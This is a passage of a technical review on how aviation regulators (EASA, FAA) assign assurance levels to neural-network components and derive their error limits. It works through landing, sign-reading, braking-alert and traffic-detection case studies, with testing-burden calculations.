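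The FAA concentrates on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of that model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for the landing network.

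| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Corners within two pixels of the labels on average |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | No runway reported in images of open sea |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average sideways error below 3 metres on new approaches |
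| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence in the 3-metre figure |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Normal camera noise shifts the position by less than half a metre |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Images for every combination of sun angle and runway surface |

None of the six is the probability of a failure mode, although expected error comes close.

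Suppose the landing network misplaces the runway in 1 image in 1,000, and its requirement allows 1 in 500. For EASA, the applicant has to turn the measured rate into a probability that the safety team can use. Under the draft standard, the network counts as correct because it meets its threshold, but the presentation leaves open whether the permitted errors appear in the fault tree. The FAA would also want to know how the network behaves outside its domain and reacts to noise.

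These positions can be reconciled if the safety team derives the threshold from the probability target, because a "correct" model is then one whose error rate is low enough. Pai's paper attempts this derivation, and parts of the work have fed into the joint group's discussions. But if developers choose the threshold because their network can meet it, a "correct" model may still have an error rate too high for the probability target.

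### EASA's nine steps from failure mode to requirement

EASA gives an example of how an applicant might get from a failure mode to a safety requirement. The following steps apply that example to the landing system, using invented figures.

1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the learned item and the conventional processing around it. Here a corrected camera image goes in and four runway corners come out, from which other software calculates the aircraft's position.
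2. List the constituent's failure modes. This example follows one of them, "right runway, wrong position".
3. Choose a metric and set a provisional threshold that would meet the safety objective. The average error in pixels would be a poor metric, since an average of one pixel can hide an occasional error of a hundred. The share of images that put the aircraft more than 8 metres off sideways is closer to the hazard.
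4. Work out how the metric translates into a probability of the failure mode. Suppose the error exceeds 8 metres in 0.2% of the development images.
5. Bound how much worse the model could be on new images, and add a margin. Suppose the bound is 0.1 percentage points.
6. Repeat the translation with the margin included, which gives 0.3%.
7. Analyse how post-processing changes the probability. Software that discards sudden jumps in position might cut it to 0.1%.
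8. Study the cases with unusually large errors, find out where in the operational design domain they cluster, and reduce them, for instance by prohibiting use in haze.
9. Derive the safety requirements from all of this.

The 0.2% in step 4 is the in-sample error, the model's error on the data used to develop it. The out-of-sample error is its error on new inputs from the operational design domain, which nobody can measure completely. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

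out-of-sample error = in-sample error + generalisation gap

MOC-SA-01-8 allows an applicant to estimate the probability of a failure mode from the out-of-sample error, provided that the in-sample error uses a metric that reflects the hazard. The applicant can bound the gap between the two errors using the model's complexity or its results on data held back from training. Complexity matters because a more flexible model can memorise more of its training data, but bounds based on it tend to be very loose for networks with millions of parameters. If a bound requires an impractical margin, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the architecture.

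Step 4 is generally the hardest to carry out, but it is simple for a model that outputs yes or no, because each wrong "no" is a missed object. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, addresses MOC-SA-01-7 by connecting such a classifier's performance metrics directly to its failure mode. For a network that outputs positions, this connection depends on the limits the safety team has set on the size and duration of an error.

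EASA also warns that in-sample and out-of-sample errors are averages. Suppose haze affects 1% of images, and the landing network is wrong on 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Its average error is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. If haze becomes twice as common, the average rises to about 0.5%, although the network has not changed and a crew in haze still faces a 20% error rate.

The FAA's probability targets are also averages over a fleet, so using an average is not wrong in itself. But the average over a set of images matches the average over a fleet's operations only if both contain the same mix of conditions. The bound in step 5 also holds only for "almost all" data sets, which leaves a small chance that the developers collected an unrepresentative one.

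### How much testing a low error rate takes

The rule that it takes about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure to rule out an error probability of *p* comes from a short calculation. If the true probability were *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small *p* gives *n* ≥ ln 20 ÷ *p* ≈ 3/*p*

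If each trial is one flight hour, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need the following times.

| Error probability to rule out, per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | About 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

These are minimums, and if one failure occurs, the 10⁻⁵ row needs about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 28 times lower than the limit. If the developers retrain the network after a failure, they have a new function and must either start counting again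 or argue that the old hours still apply.

Dividing the job between a network and a monitor does not remove this burden as easily as the arithmetic suggests. In the best case for the landing system, the estimator is wrong 10⁻⁵ times per hour and the monitor misses one error in 10,000. Demonstrating the estimator's error rate takes 300,000 hours. Demonstrating the monitor's miss rate takes 30,000 estimator errors, all of them caught. If those errors had to occur naturally, at one per 100,000 hours, the manufacturer would need 3 billion hours, the same time it would take to test the whole system for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

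Engineers can get around this by testing the monitor with artificial errors, since a conventional program can process millions of false positions in an afternoon. But these tests show only that the monitor catches the kinds of error the engineers thought to inject, not that it works in the conditions that make the network fail. That again depends on whether the errors are independent.

Simulation can supply many more trials for the network as well, if the applicant can show that simulated images are close enough to real ones. That claim needs its own evidence, and a flaw in the simulator affects every simulated trial.

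### Why a rate per image is not a rate per hour

Developers usually measure errors per image, whereas the FAA sets targets per flight hour. Converting a per-image rate to an hourly rate requires knowing how the errors cluster as well as the number of images in an hour.

Suppose the landing network examines ten images per second during the last minute of the approach, 600 in all, and is wrong on 1 in 10,000. Assume guidance becomes misleading only after 20 wrong images in a row, which takes two seconds. As before, each approach ends a two-hour flight.

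| How the wrong images occur | Misleading guidance per approach | Per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | Effectively never | Effectively never |
| In runs of 20 (2 seconds) | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| In runs of 60 (6 seconds) | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| For the whole approach | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

All four rows have the same error rate per image. Real errors are much more likely to resemble the lower rows than the first, because successive images are very similar. The applicant therefore has to record how long errors last as well as how many there are.

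### Deriving a network's error limit from a safety target

Pai works through a conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network examines camera images for the sign, and conventional software confirms the sign if at least 6 of the last 12 results are detections. The safety assessment allows a 2 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign per taxi operation ("Levels assigned in published projects" covers where such figures come from).

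The software fails to confirm the sign when the network misses it in at least 7 of the 12 images. If each image has the same miss probability *p*, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of that:

P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would be good enough. The method gives developers a target before training. In testing, the target is a recall of at least 0.9, where recall is the share of real signs that the network finds.

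The next question is how many test images it takes to trust a measured rate of 0.1. Pai allows a tolerance *ε* of 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a chance *δ* of 1 in 1,000 that the true rate lies further from the measured one than that. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of independent samples:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) ÷ 2*ε*² = ln 2000 ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

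In this simple form, the inequality holds for test images not used in training. It makes no assumption about how the images are distributed, which is why Pai calls the result pessimistic. The number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would require about 38 billion samples, so this bound is of little use for very low error rates.

The weak point is the assumption of independence, which Pai admits does not hold. The 12 images come from one camera moving towards one sign. Suppose low sun affects 1% of taxi operations, and the network misses the sign in 90% of images in low sun and 9% in all other conditions. The average miss rate is 9.8%, which meets the requirement. But in low sun the software almost always fails to confirm the sign, so it misses about 1 sign in 100 overall, 50 times the limit.

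Pai replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements. The developer then has to verify the finished system on realistic image sequences, without relying on the assumption, against both the per-image limit and the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is a fair answer, but by the 3/*p* rule, verifying the original limit takes about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign. The requirement of 0.1 per image is useful as a design target, but meeting it proves very little about the system.

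Pai also assumes a working camera and no other objects that resemble the sign, and leaves false alarms for later work. He notes that this makes the present requirements too optimistic.

### Estimating a landing network's failure probability

Durand and colleagues instead start with an existing network and estimate its failure probability. In their table of landing functions, only the conventional functions that provide the aircraft's attitude and heading have targets of 10⁻⁹ per approach. The target for the learned runway detector is 10⁻⁴ per approach.

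On the validation images, the detector's average precision was 0.99 out of 1 for locating runway corners and 0.89 for drawing a box around the runway. Average precision combines results across several levels of strictness about how closely a detection must match the correct answer. The scores are useful for comparing networks, but neither can be converted into a probability of missing a runway on an approach.

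To estimate the detector's probability of failure, Durand and colleagues use Bayesian safety validation. They describe the operating conditions with a few parameters, in this demonstration only the angle of the approach path and the distance to the runway, and assume how often each value occurs. An algorithm chooses which conditions to simulate, concentrating on those most informative about where the detector begins to fail. It uses the results to build a fast approximate model of the boundary between success and failure, then weights the failure region by how often aircraft are expected to be in it.

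They deliberately stopped after 33 iterations to show what an applicant could do with a disappointing result. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the target of 10⁻⁴. One remedy was to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. This brought the estimate down to the target without changing the network, because it excluded the images on which the network performed poorly.

A few dozen simulated points are too few to establish a probability of 10⁻⁴ by counting, so the estimate depends on the approximate model being right between the points and on the simulator being realistic. The estimate also leaves out anything the parameters do not describe. If the detector failed in certain cloud shadows, a map of angle and distance would not show it. For a real project, Durand and colleagues would extend the list of parameters and check both the simulator and the boundary with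 flight tests.

A data set of respectable size may contain little direct evidence. The 3,488 test images come from only nine flights. If each flight counted as one independent trial, nine successes would only rule out a failure probability above about 28% with 95% confidence.

Ordinary operations could supply much more data. Xwing, the company behind the work, had a cargo airline that made more than 400 flights a week. If the airline recorded the detector's output on one approach per flight, without using that output, it would collect the 30,000 approaches needed for a target of 10⁻⁴ in about 75 weeks. A target of 10⁻⁷ would take more than 1,400 years.

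### Whether a low error rate can replace a high level

Durand and colleagues want both a computed failure probability and a development process that matches the assigned assurance level. An assurance level substitutes for a measurement that nobody could make, so it seems reasonable to drop the level once the measurement exists. Durand and colleagues go some way in this direction. They treat the network as a closed box, much as engineers qualify hardware, and suggest that records of the training data may matter less for certification than the final model and the images that test it.

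Learning assurance and measured error rates are both needed, because a test score is only as reliable as the process that produced the test images. If labellers marked the runway lights instead of the edge of the pavement, a network that learned to copy them would score very well on test images with the same mistake. Learning assurance is meant to find such problems, which further tests on the same images would not reveal.

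The time available for testing also limits which assurance levels measured error rates can support. With a large fleet and enough time, a manufacturer can demonstrate a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the target for a major failure condition, which calls for level C. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, testing cannot demonstrate the target rate in any useful time, so a claim to level A or B based on error rates alone would rest mostly on extrapolation.

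A high assurance level cannot replace a low error rate. The objectives require developers to evaluate the network on separate data and report the result, but careful evaluation may show with high confidence that the network misplaces the runway on 1 approach in 100. The developers would then have done everything expected at level C, but the landing system would still need a better network or a design that tolerates the errors.

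The assurance level is better understood as a measure of how far to trust the error rate. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a regulatory notice, comes close to this view. It calls for developers to define performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. The safety case should also include the uncertainty in any risk estimate. An applicant could apply this principle under EASA's guidance by reporting each error rate with its confidence limits, the conditions it covers and the number of independent approaches supporting it.

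The case for letting a measurement replace part of the assurance process is strongest when a function has few enough inputs to check them all. For example, comparing a collision avoidance network with its lookup table at every point gives the network's exact error rate over those points. The program that runs the network still needs an assurance level, because the comparison checks the network's answers but not the code that delivers them to the pilot.

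## Levels assigned in published projects

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, has agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network meets the regulations at level D. The other projects described here are studies that applied the rules to realistic designs. One had EASA staff on the team, but no authority had to accept the results of any of them.

### A cruise-level adviser

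An airliner's most efficient altitude changes during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and the wind varies. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a suitable altitude to the pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing.

Collins chose a low-criticality function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk. The function has level D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides. Level D implies that the worst failure condition is minor. If the network recommends a poor altitude, the likely result is wasted fuel. Recommending an altitude above what the aircraft can safely fly would be worse, and the classification relies on the pilots to reject it.

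The FAA settled the matter through an issue paper, a document in which it and an applicant resolve a certification question that existing guidance does not answer. Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and how Collins had collected them, the training process, and the test results. The FAA then approved the issue paper, which records the agreed means of compliance and applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

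The FAA uses an issue paper to tell Collins what evidence it will accept when the company seeks approval for a product. The paper does not itself approve any equipment. The FAA decides these questions case by case, so another manufacturer with a different network cannot count on the same terms.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that being a sub-component of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance required of the network. The only level below its level D was E. The FAA's position follows from the ordinary rules, because a network whose error alone produces a bad recommendation is a failure set with one member. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no independent monitor, so the case does not show whether one would have justified a lower level.

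The network replaces an existing algorithm, so Collins can presumably check it against the original, as with other surrogate models. The evidence that satisfied the FAA in this case may therefore not be enough for a vision network, even at level D.

### Candidates for EASA's first approvals

EASA uses Certification Review Items much as the FAA uses issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In the undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named two likely candidates for the following 12 months. One was a runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which warns the crew if the aircraft may be unable to stop on the remaining runway. The other was traffic detection.

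Both accounts are predictions, and neither gives an assurance level. If EASA applied the limits in Issue 2 of its concept paper, the learned parts would have level C or D. The predictions cannot show how EASA applies its architecture rules to a real product. That would require the product's hazard assessment and allocation of levels, as well as news of its approval.

### How a network can meet DO-178C at level D

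A manufacturer could also try to show that a network meets the existing software standard as written. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that this is possible at level D for a network that stops learning before it enters service. They propose a particular order of work:

1. Engineers write ordinary textual requirements for what the network must do, including its performance. These serve as both system requirements and high-level software requirements.
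2. They train the network as part of system development, before the software process under DO-178C begins.
3. They hand the trained network to the programmers as a design. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so the programmers can write source code directly from it. In DO-178C's terms, the network takes the place of the low-level requirements.
4. The programmers produce the executable program, and testers check it against the textual requirements.

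Treating a model as the low-level requirements is common in model-based development, which has its own DO-178C supplement, DO-331. The benefit for machine learning is that nobody has to explain the weights. Under DO-178C, reviewers would be expected to trace the low-level requirements and judge whether they are accurate and consistent at level C, but those objectives do not apply at level D.

A team can handle seven of the nine verification objectives at level D in the usual way. Six concern the high-level requirements and tests of the finished program, and the seventh concerns whether the tests cover the high-level requirements. An objective on keeping software of different levels apart does not matter if everything is at level D.

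The remaining objective, on parameter data files, could defeat the argument. A parameter data file changes what a program does without changing its executable code, and a file of network weights fits that description. If the weights were stored this way, DO-178C would require the team to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they rule out storing the weights in such a file. The developer presumably has to build the weights into the program and produce a new executable after every retraining.

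Compliance depends on how the developer packages the weights, even though the network produces the same outputs either way. This suggests that the level D objectives are a poor guide to whether a network works well. Tests against the high-level requirements would expose a network that performs badly on the test images, but DO-178C has no objective for checking whether those images represent the airports where the aircraft will fly.

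Regulators have wanted more than this argument provides. The FAA received an account of the training data and process for the cruise-level adviser, and EASA applies some of its learning assurance objectives at every level. Dmitriev and colleagues make a good case that DO-178C is no obstacle at level D, but a manufacturer would still need to agree with the regulator on what evidence to provide about the data.

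### One sign reader at three levels

The argument fails at level C, where the network would have to satisfy the objectives for low-level requirements. The level C objective for test coverage does not help either. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich's Institute of Flight System Dynamics have used a hypothetical system to explore the higher levels. As the aircraft taxis, a network finds and classifies the signs beside runways and taxiways in images from a forward-facing camera. In slides for the joint standards group, the researchers describe three possible roles for the system, all of which use the vision network.

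| Role | What the system does | Pilot's part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot assistance | Announces the signs | In full charge | D |
| Safety monitor | Announces signs and makes an emergency stop at "do not enter" signs | Can override | C |
| Autonomous operation | Supports fully autonomous movement of an uncrewed aircraft on the ground | None | A or B |

If the network misses a "do not enter" sign in the assistance role, the pilot can still see the sign through the windscreen. In the autonomous role, the aircraft may taxi onto a runway that another aircraft is using. The same mistake therefore requires level D in the assistance role and level A or B in the autonomous role, so a network's assurance level is meaningful only for a stated use.

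*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) raises the system from level D to level C by combining architectural mitigation with assurance techniques specific to machine learning. For a major failure condition, ARP4754 allows two independent members at level D. A design using this option could apply the 2022 argument to each member separately and avoid the level C objectives that a network cannot meet.

That route would depend mainly on showing that the two networks are independent, which would be hard because both read the same camera image. EASA's rule against reduction would also block the route if both networks belonged to one ML constituent, because each would then need level C. The extension is therefore a useful exercise in applying the rules, but it supports learned functions at level C much less than the FAA's agreement with Collins supports them at level D.

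### An emergency braking alert

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents the original safety assessment for the No Entry sign system that Pai uses as an example. The system is meant to stop an aircraft from entering a taxiway in the wrong direction or straying onto a road. Its controller can alert the crew and activate the brakes.

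In Pai's summary of the hazard assessment, the alert has two failure conditions of interest: loss without the crew's knowledge, and malfunction. Both are minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots already look for the signs and slow down when they see one. The alert is extra protection for a distracted crew.

In the fault tree, signs missed by the network may cause at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. This is about a tenth of the 4 × 10⁻³ allowed for the whole alert function over an average flight, which the study assumes lasts four hours. The study also assumes that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so the allowance is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai derives the network's performance requirements from this figure.

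The alert also has to come early enough for the pilot to stop. The study assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.43 metres per second), a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft covers about 46 metres during the reaction and another 20 while stopping. The system must be able to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, which leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to find it. The software examines 12 images at a time, so on these figures it needs about ten images per second.

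Pai corrects the original 2024 study, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A missing alert can also be a malfunction, because a network can overlook a sign while the camera, computer and warning system all work normally. Pai therefore divides malfunction into false alerts and missing alerts. Loss and malfunction are both minor here, so the correction does not change the severity. In a system where malfunction is worse than loss, the same mistake could give a learned function too low an assurance level.

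The alert has a single-channel architecture with no monitor or second sensor, so a fault in any element can make the whole function fail. The pilots provide nearly all the protection. Pai does not state an assurance level, but minor failure conditions would require level D.

An applicant might have to defend the minor classification, because the FAA presumes that the loss of an alert is major unless the applicant shows otherwise. The classification also assumes that pilots who have come to trust the alert will keep looking for signs as carefully as before. It does not cover automatic braking, which Pai leaves out of scope. An automatic braking system could brake for a sign that is not there, perhaps with another aircraft close behind. The Munich slides assign level C to a sign reader that makes emergency stops.

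### Visual traffic detection with and without a pilot

Cima and colleagues published the most detailed of these hazard assessments in their joint study for EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Their system uses a 12-megapixel camera in the nose to look for other aircraft during daytime flights in good visibility. It supplements existing collision avoidance equipment, which cannot detect aircraft that don't transmit signals.

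Conventional software cuts each image into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. A neural network draws a box around each possible aircraft and assigns it a category, such as helicopter or drone, and a confidence value. Conventional tracking software then links the boxes across successive images, discards isolated detections and estimates the time to collision.

Detecting aircraft in images is hard enough that errors are certain. A distant helicopter may occupy a single pixel. In one of Daedalean's images, a network misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter, possibly because the training images included a type of helicopter with a cone-shaped mount under its rotor.

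Cima and colleagues assessed the system both as an adviser to a pilot and as a source of information for a fully autonomous aircraft. The table summarizes the main results. A "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure condition | Adviser to a pilot | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Announced loss, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Announced loss, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
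| Unannounced loss, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, detected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong information, undetected, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, undetected, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The study does not divide announced loss for a pilot, or undetected wrong information for the autonomous aircraft, according to whether there is a threat. Wrong information can be catastrophic for the autonomous aircraft even when there is no other traffic, because the aircraft might dive close to the ground to avoid traffic that does not exist.

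The advisory version has hazardous failure conditions, which would call for level B on severity alone. The cruise-level adviser also only makes suggestions, but it has level D because pilots can compare a recommended altitude with other information before acting on it. If the traffic display fails to show an aircraft, pilots have nothing to check. They would have to spot the aircraft themselves, and the system is installed because they sometimes fail to.

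Even the hazardous classification is based on the assumption that the crew will look out as carefully with the system as without it. If pilots look out less carefully because the display is usually right, an undetected error could be worse than its classification in the table. Cima and colleagues are more cautious about air traffic control, assuming that it may not be available to notice a potential collision.

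The study seems inconsistent in how it classifies two failures that both leave the crew without traffic warnings. It classifies an unannounced loss of the whole system as hazardous when a threat is present. But if the system works and its data do not reach the display, it classifies the failure as major whether or not there is a threat. The display failure may be easier to notice, which could explain the lower classification, but the study does not give that reason. A manufacturer that copied the table could assign too low a level to the display link.

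Cima and colleagues also drew up a fault tree and assigned assurance levels, but the public version omits both for confidentiality. It shows how serious each failure would be, but not what level the team gave the network.

### The case for keeping the network's level high

In the public version, Cima and colleagues conclude from a general argument that the network, its tracking software and the monitor for unusual inputs should together have a relatively high assurance level, and that adding a system to bound their behaviour cannot reduce it. By such a system they mean the architecture in ASTM F3269, where a monitor switches from an unassured function to a dependable backup.

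A safe backup may not always be available. One example is a taxiing system that uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, or if a conventional vision program's output differs from the network's. Stopping is simple, but it may be dangerous on a runway.

They also doubt that a simple monitor can recognise danger. If the monitor has to be as complex as the network, they would rather put the effort into the main system. The switch between the two systems can also add hazards, and they blame failures of this type of architecture for the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

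Finally, even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures and would not make the network perform its function. The paper argues that learning assurance should be the main safeguard because it already limits how often the network errs.

These objections are persuasive for traffic detection, because no other equipment on board can detect an aircraft that sends no signals. They apply less to the landing example, where the monitor has satellite navigation. The point about a perfect monitor is also weaker than it seems, because it matters for reliability, but safety depends on how severe a detected failure is, which the study's own hazard table gives.

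For the pilot's version, detecting the wrong information reduces the worst case from hazardous to minor. If an independent monitor existed, ARP4754 would allow level C for both the network and the monitor, or level D for the network and level B for the monitor. For the autonomous version, detection reduces the severity only from catastrophic to hazardous. A network error would still be hazardous even if the monitor worked perfectly, so the network would need at least level B, one level above EASA's cap. Under these classifications, no monitor could make the autonomous version acceptable to EASA under Issue 2 unless it came with a backup that could keep detecting traffic.

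The meaning of EASA's rule against reducing levels inside an ML constituent is disputed. On the broad reading, even a monitor outside the constituent cannot lower its level. The traffic study gives this reading some support, for two reasons. Cima and colleagues say that surrounding equipment cannot lower the level of the group they want to keep at a high level, and that group closely resembles a constituent. Guillaume Soudain, whom EASA names as the author of Issue 2, also contributed to the study.

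The support is limited, though. The study is three years older than Issue 2 and states that it is not binding advice. It argues against relying on a monitor in place of assurance for the network, whereas under ARP4754 the network in a catastrophic failure set would still need at least level C. Cima and colleagues also leave open whether future work might find a way to credit run-time monitoring. Still, a manufacturer that depends on the narrow reading has one more reason to ask EASA early.

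### Advisory functions and catastrophic failure sets

The functions at level D, stated or implied, advise pilots on tasks they already do themselves, such as choosing an altitude or reading signs, and can still do if the learned component is wrong or gives no output. An advisory function can have hazardous failure conditions when the pilots cannot easily do the task themselves, as with traffic they have not seen. An advisory role therefore does not reliably indicate level D, and an applicant has to show what the crew would notice and do for each failure.

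The projects provide almost no evidence about a learned part inside a catastrophic failure set. The autonomous traffic detector has catastrophic failure conditions, but its allocation of levels is confidential. The autonomous sign reader has level A or B, but the slides assign that level to the whole role and don't divide it among parts. The landing example depends on assigning a network level C because an independent level A monitor protects the aircraft from the network's errors. No regulator has publicly accepted that arrangement in any of these projects.

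Other published examples are closer in subject but are also studies. EASA's Issue 2 works through a visual landing guidance system developed with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing. EASA calls such use cases demonstrators and says it has partially applied its guidance to them. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues show how safety assessments at several levels can find failure conditions specific to machine learning, using the example of an AI-assisted system for aligning an aircraft with the runway. Such studies can reveal gaps in a method before anyone builds a product, but they cannot show what a regulator would accept.

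In the table, "implied" marks a severity or level that follows from the usual correspondence between the two.

| Project | Worst failure condition | Level of the learned part | Protection relied on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser | Minor (implied) | D | Pilot decides | FAA approved the means of compliance |
| Sign reader, pilot assistance | Minor (implied) | D | Pilot reads the signs | Paper study |
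| Sign reader, safety monitor | Major (implied) | C for the role | Pilot can override; the 2023 extension to level C adds architectural mitigation | Paper study |
| Sign reader, autonomous | Hazardous or catastrophic (implied) | A or B for the role | None specified | Level assigned in slides only |
| Emergency braking alert | Minor | D (implied) | Pilot looks for the signs; single channel | Paper study |
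| Traffic detection, pilot advisory | Hazardous | Confidential; B on severity alone | Pilot's lookout | Joint study with EASA |
| Traffic detection, autonomous | Catastrophic | Confidential; A on severity alone | Confidential | Joint study with EASA |
| EASA's early candidates | Not stated | Not stated; C at most under Issue 2 | Not stated | Approvals predicted by Dubois |
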